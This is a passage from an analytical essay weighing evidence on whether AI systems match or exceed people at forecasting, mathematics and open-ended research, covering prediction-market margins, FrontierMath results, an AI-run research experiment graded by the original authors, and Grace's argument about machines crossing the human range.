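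Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as support, because if nobody can improve on the price, it may be close to the best possible forecast. But prices on some markets have been badly wrong. A developer at the forecasting company Preseen used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. With many people gambling, one may do this well by luck, and Alexander reports that the developer doesn't expect to repeat the result because his AI has already made most of the easy profits. Still, such profits are easier to explain if many prices can be improved on.

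### How much room a small margin leaves

An older study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor. In it, the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that these percentages are differences in root mean squared error, which is hard to interpret. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.

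Suppose that home teams win 55% of their games, and a simple model gives every home team a 55% chance. Its error is 0.497. The home team's real chance is 70% in half the games and 40% in the other half, and a second forecaster knows which games are which. Nothing else about the games is predictable, so nobody could do better. Her error is 0.474, less than 5% lower than the model's. Yet if a bookmaker used the simple model to set fair odds, she would make an average profit of 27 cents per dollar bet on home teams with a 70% chance.

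A lead of a few per cent can therefore be worth a lot, and it can also be the largest lead possible. We can't tell from the 3% and 6% how much better than those markets a forecaster could be. That depends on how predictable the events were, and usually the only way to find out is to build a better forecaster.

On present evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds. Machines have gone from clearly behind the best human forecasters to level with them, but a single cup win doesn't put them meaningfully ahead.

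*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, calls the two predictions falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting but fairer for persuasion, where AI's lead over trained people was large, although nobody has yet tested the part of the persuasion prediction about self-interest.

Machines caught up at forecasting in a similar way to how they won at persuasion. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that AI's judgement is generally worse than humans', but that it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Speed helps less when the hard part is understanding the question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional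 questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Scott Alexander that the machines were probably still behind the best superforecasters on these.

### Mathematics and open-ended research

Machines have improved much faster in mathematics. When Newman wrote in February 2025, the best models could solve about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of problems extremely difficult even for specialists. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared that tier saturated.

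Mathematical ability can extend beyond what a perfect test score shows. Newman suggests calling a machine superhuman at an exam if no single person could do better, even after careful preparation. A machine could meet that standard on a mathematics exam just by knowing more branches of the subject than any one person does. Open problems are better evidence that mathematical ability can exceed the human level, because no mathematician has solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture.

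Research also involves deciding what to try, and machines have done badly at this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and time on graphics processors for experiments. Members of the teams that wrote the original papers then graded the model's papers as if they were reviewing for a conference. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

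The AI handled all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired the computers it had rented when they kept crashing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

Its judgement was much worse. In one run it planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. It tested promising ideas on small, hand-made datasets and dropped them when they failed. Another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, acted as a reviewer and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The AI mostly responded by adding caveats to its claims instead of changing its approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the group repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

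Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Peer review is inconsistent even for papers written by people. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. But an unlucky review probably doesn't explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

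The result is evidence about how good machines are at research, but it doesn't affect P5, because people may be far below the ceiling too. Newman sees no evidence that people are near a limit in managing research, which evolution never selected them for. The result does matter if human-level AI is defined as matching people on every task. A model can settle a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades and still not be human-level in that sense, because it abandons a good idea after one poor experiment.

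### Whether machines linger at the human level

If machines passed quickly from below the weakest people to above the strongest, they would be merely human-level only briefly. One argument for expecting this is that the brains of the slowest and cleverest thinkers are almost identical, so the difference in their abilities must be tiny compared with the full range across possible minds. On this argument, a developer whose machine had reached the bottom of the human range would soon reach the top.

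Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this argument. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone who has nearly got their first home-made car to two miles an hour might conclude that it will soon be as fast as the best of them. But the slow rocket cars are slow because a part, such as the fuel tank, is broken. A mechanic could fix that in an afternoon because someone has already designed a fast car, whereas the person building the home-made car has no such design to work from.

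Differences between people may come largely from harmful mutations. If so, they persist because new mutations keep appearing while natural selection slowly removes old ones. People would vary in this way however hard it was to design a better mind, so we can learn little from the variation about how quickly engineers will progress. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines outperformed dead people long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

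A reader asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of the same design. Grace replied that it would be strange for developers to have a good design and only broken versions of it. Her reply is less convincing for language models, since developers have often made them much better by training a similar design with more data and computing power. But her main point holds, because we can't infer from the similarity of human brains how much more data or computing power a machine will need.

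Machines have crossed the human range at very different speeds in different tasks, which supports her view. Chess took about thirty years, from 1967, when the program Mac Hack first beat an amateur in a tournament, to Kasparov's defeat in 1997. Persuasion seems to have taken only a few years. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average, and their own experiments with elite debaters began in October 2025.

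In forecasting, how machines compare with people depends on the type of machine. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) follows the simple bots that Metaculus builds from standard models. Among people who answered most of the questions in the Metaculus Cup, one of these bots ranked 37th of 51 in summer 2025, and another ranked 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. Both were in the lower half, while specialised systems went on to win.

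Machines are most likely to stay near human level where they depend on people for their training data or grades. A forecaster that copies the market price will only match the crowd. In research, developers would need a reliable judge of new ideas to train an AI against. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI's own reviewer never accepted a draft, while an outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early ones. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one. Forecasts are easier to grade because events eventually show who was right. Developers can also give a bot only the information available at some past date, have it forecast what happened next, and repeat this with different instructions as often as they like, whereas a person who knows the outcome can't forget it and try again.

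Forecasting should therefore show fairly soon whether people are near the limit. In July 2026, Alexander put the best AI systems at about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the top professionals at about 36, with the machines gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the machines would catch up in about six months and lead by roughly five points six months after that. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the machines' scores should instead level off near 36.
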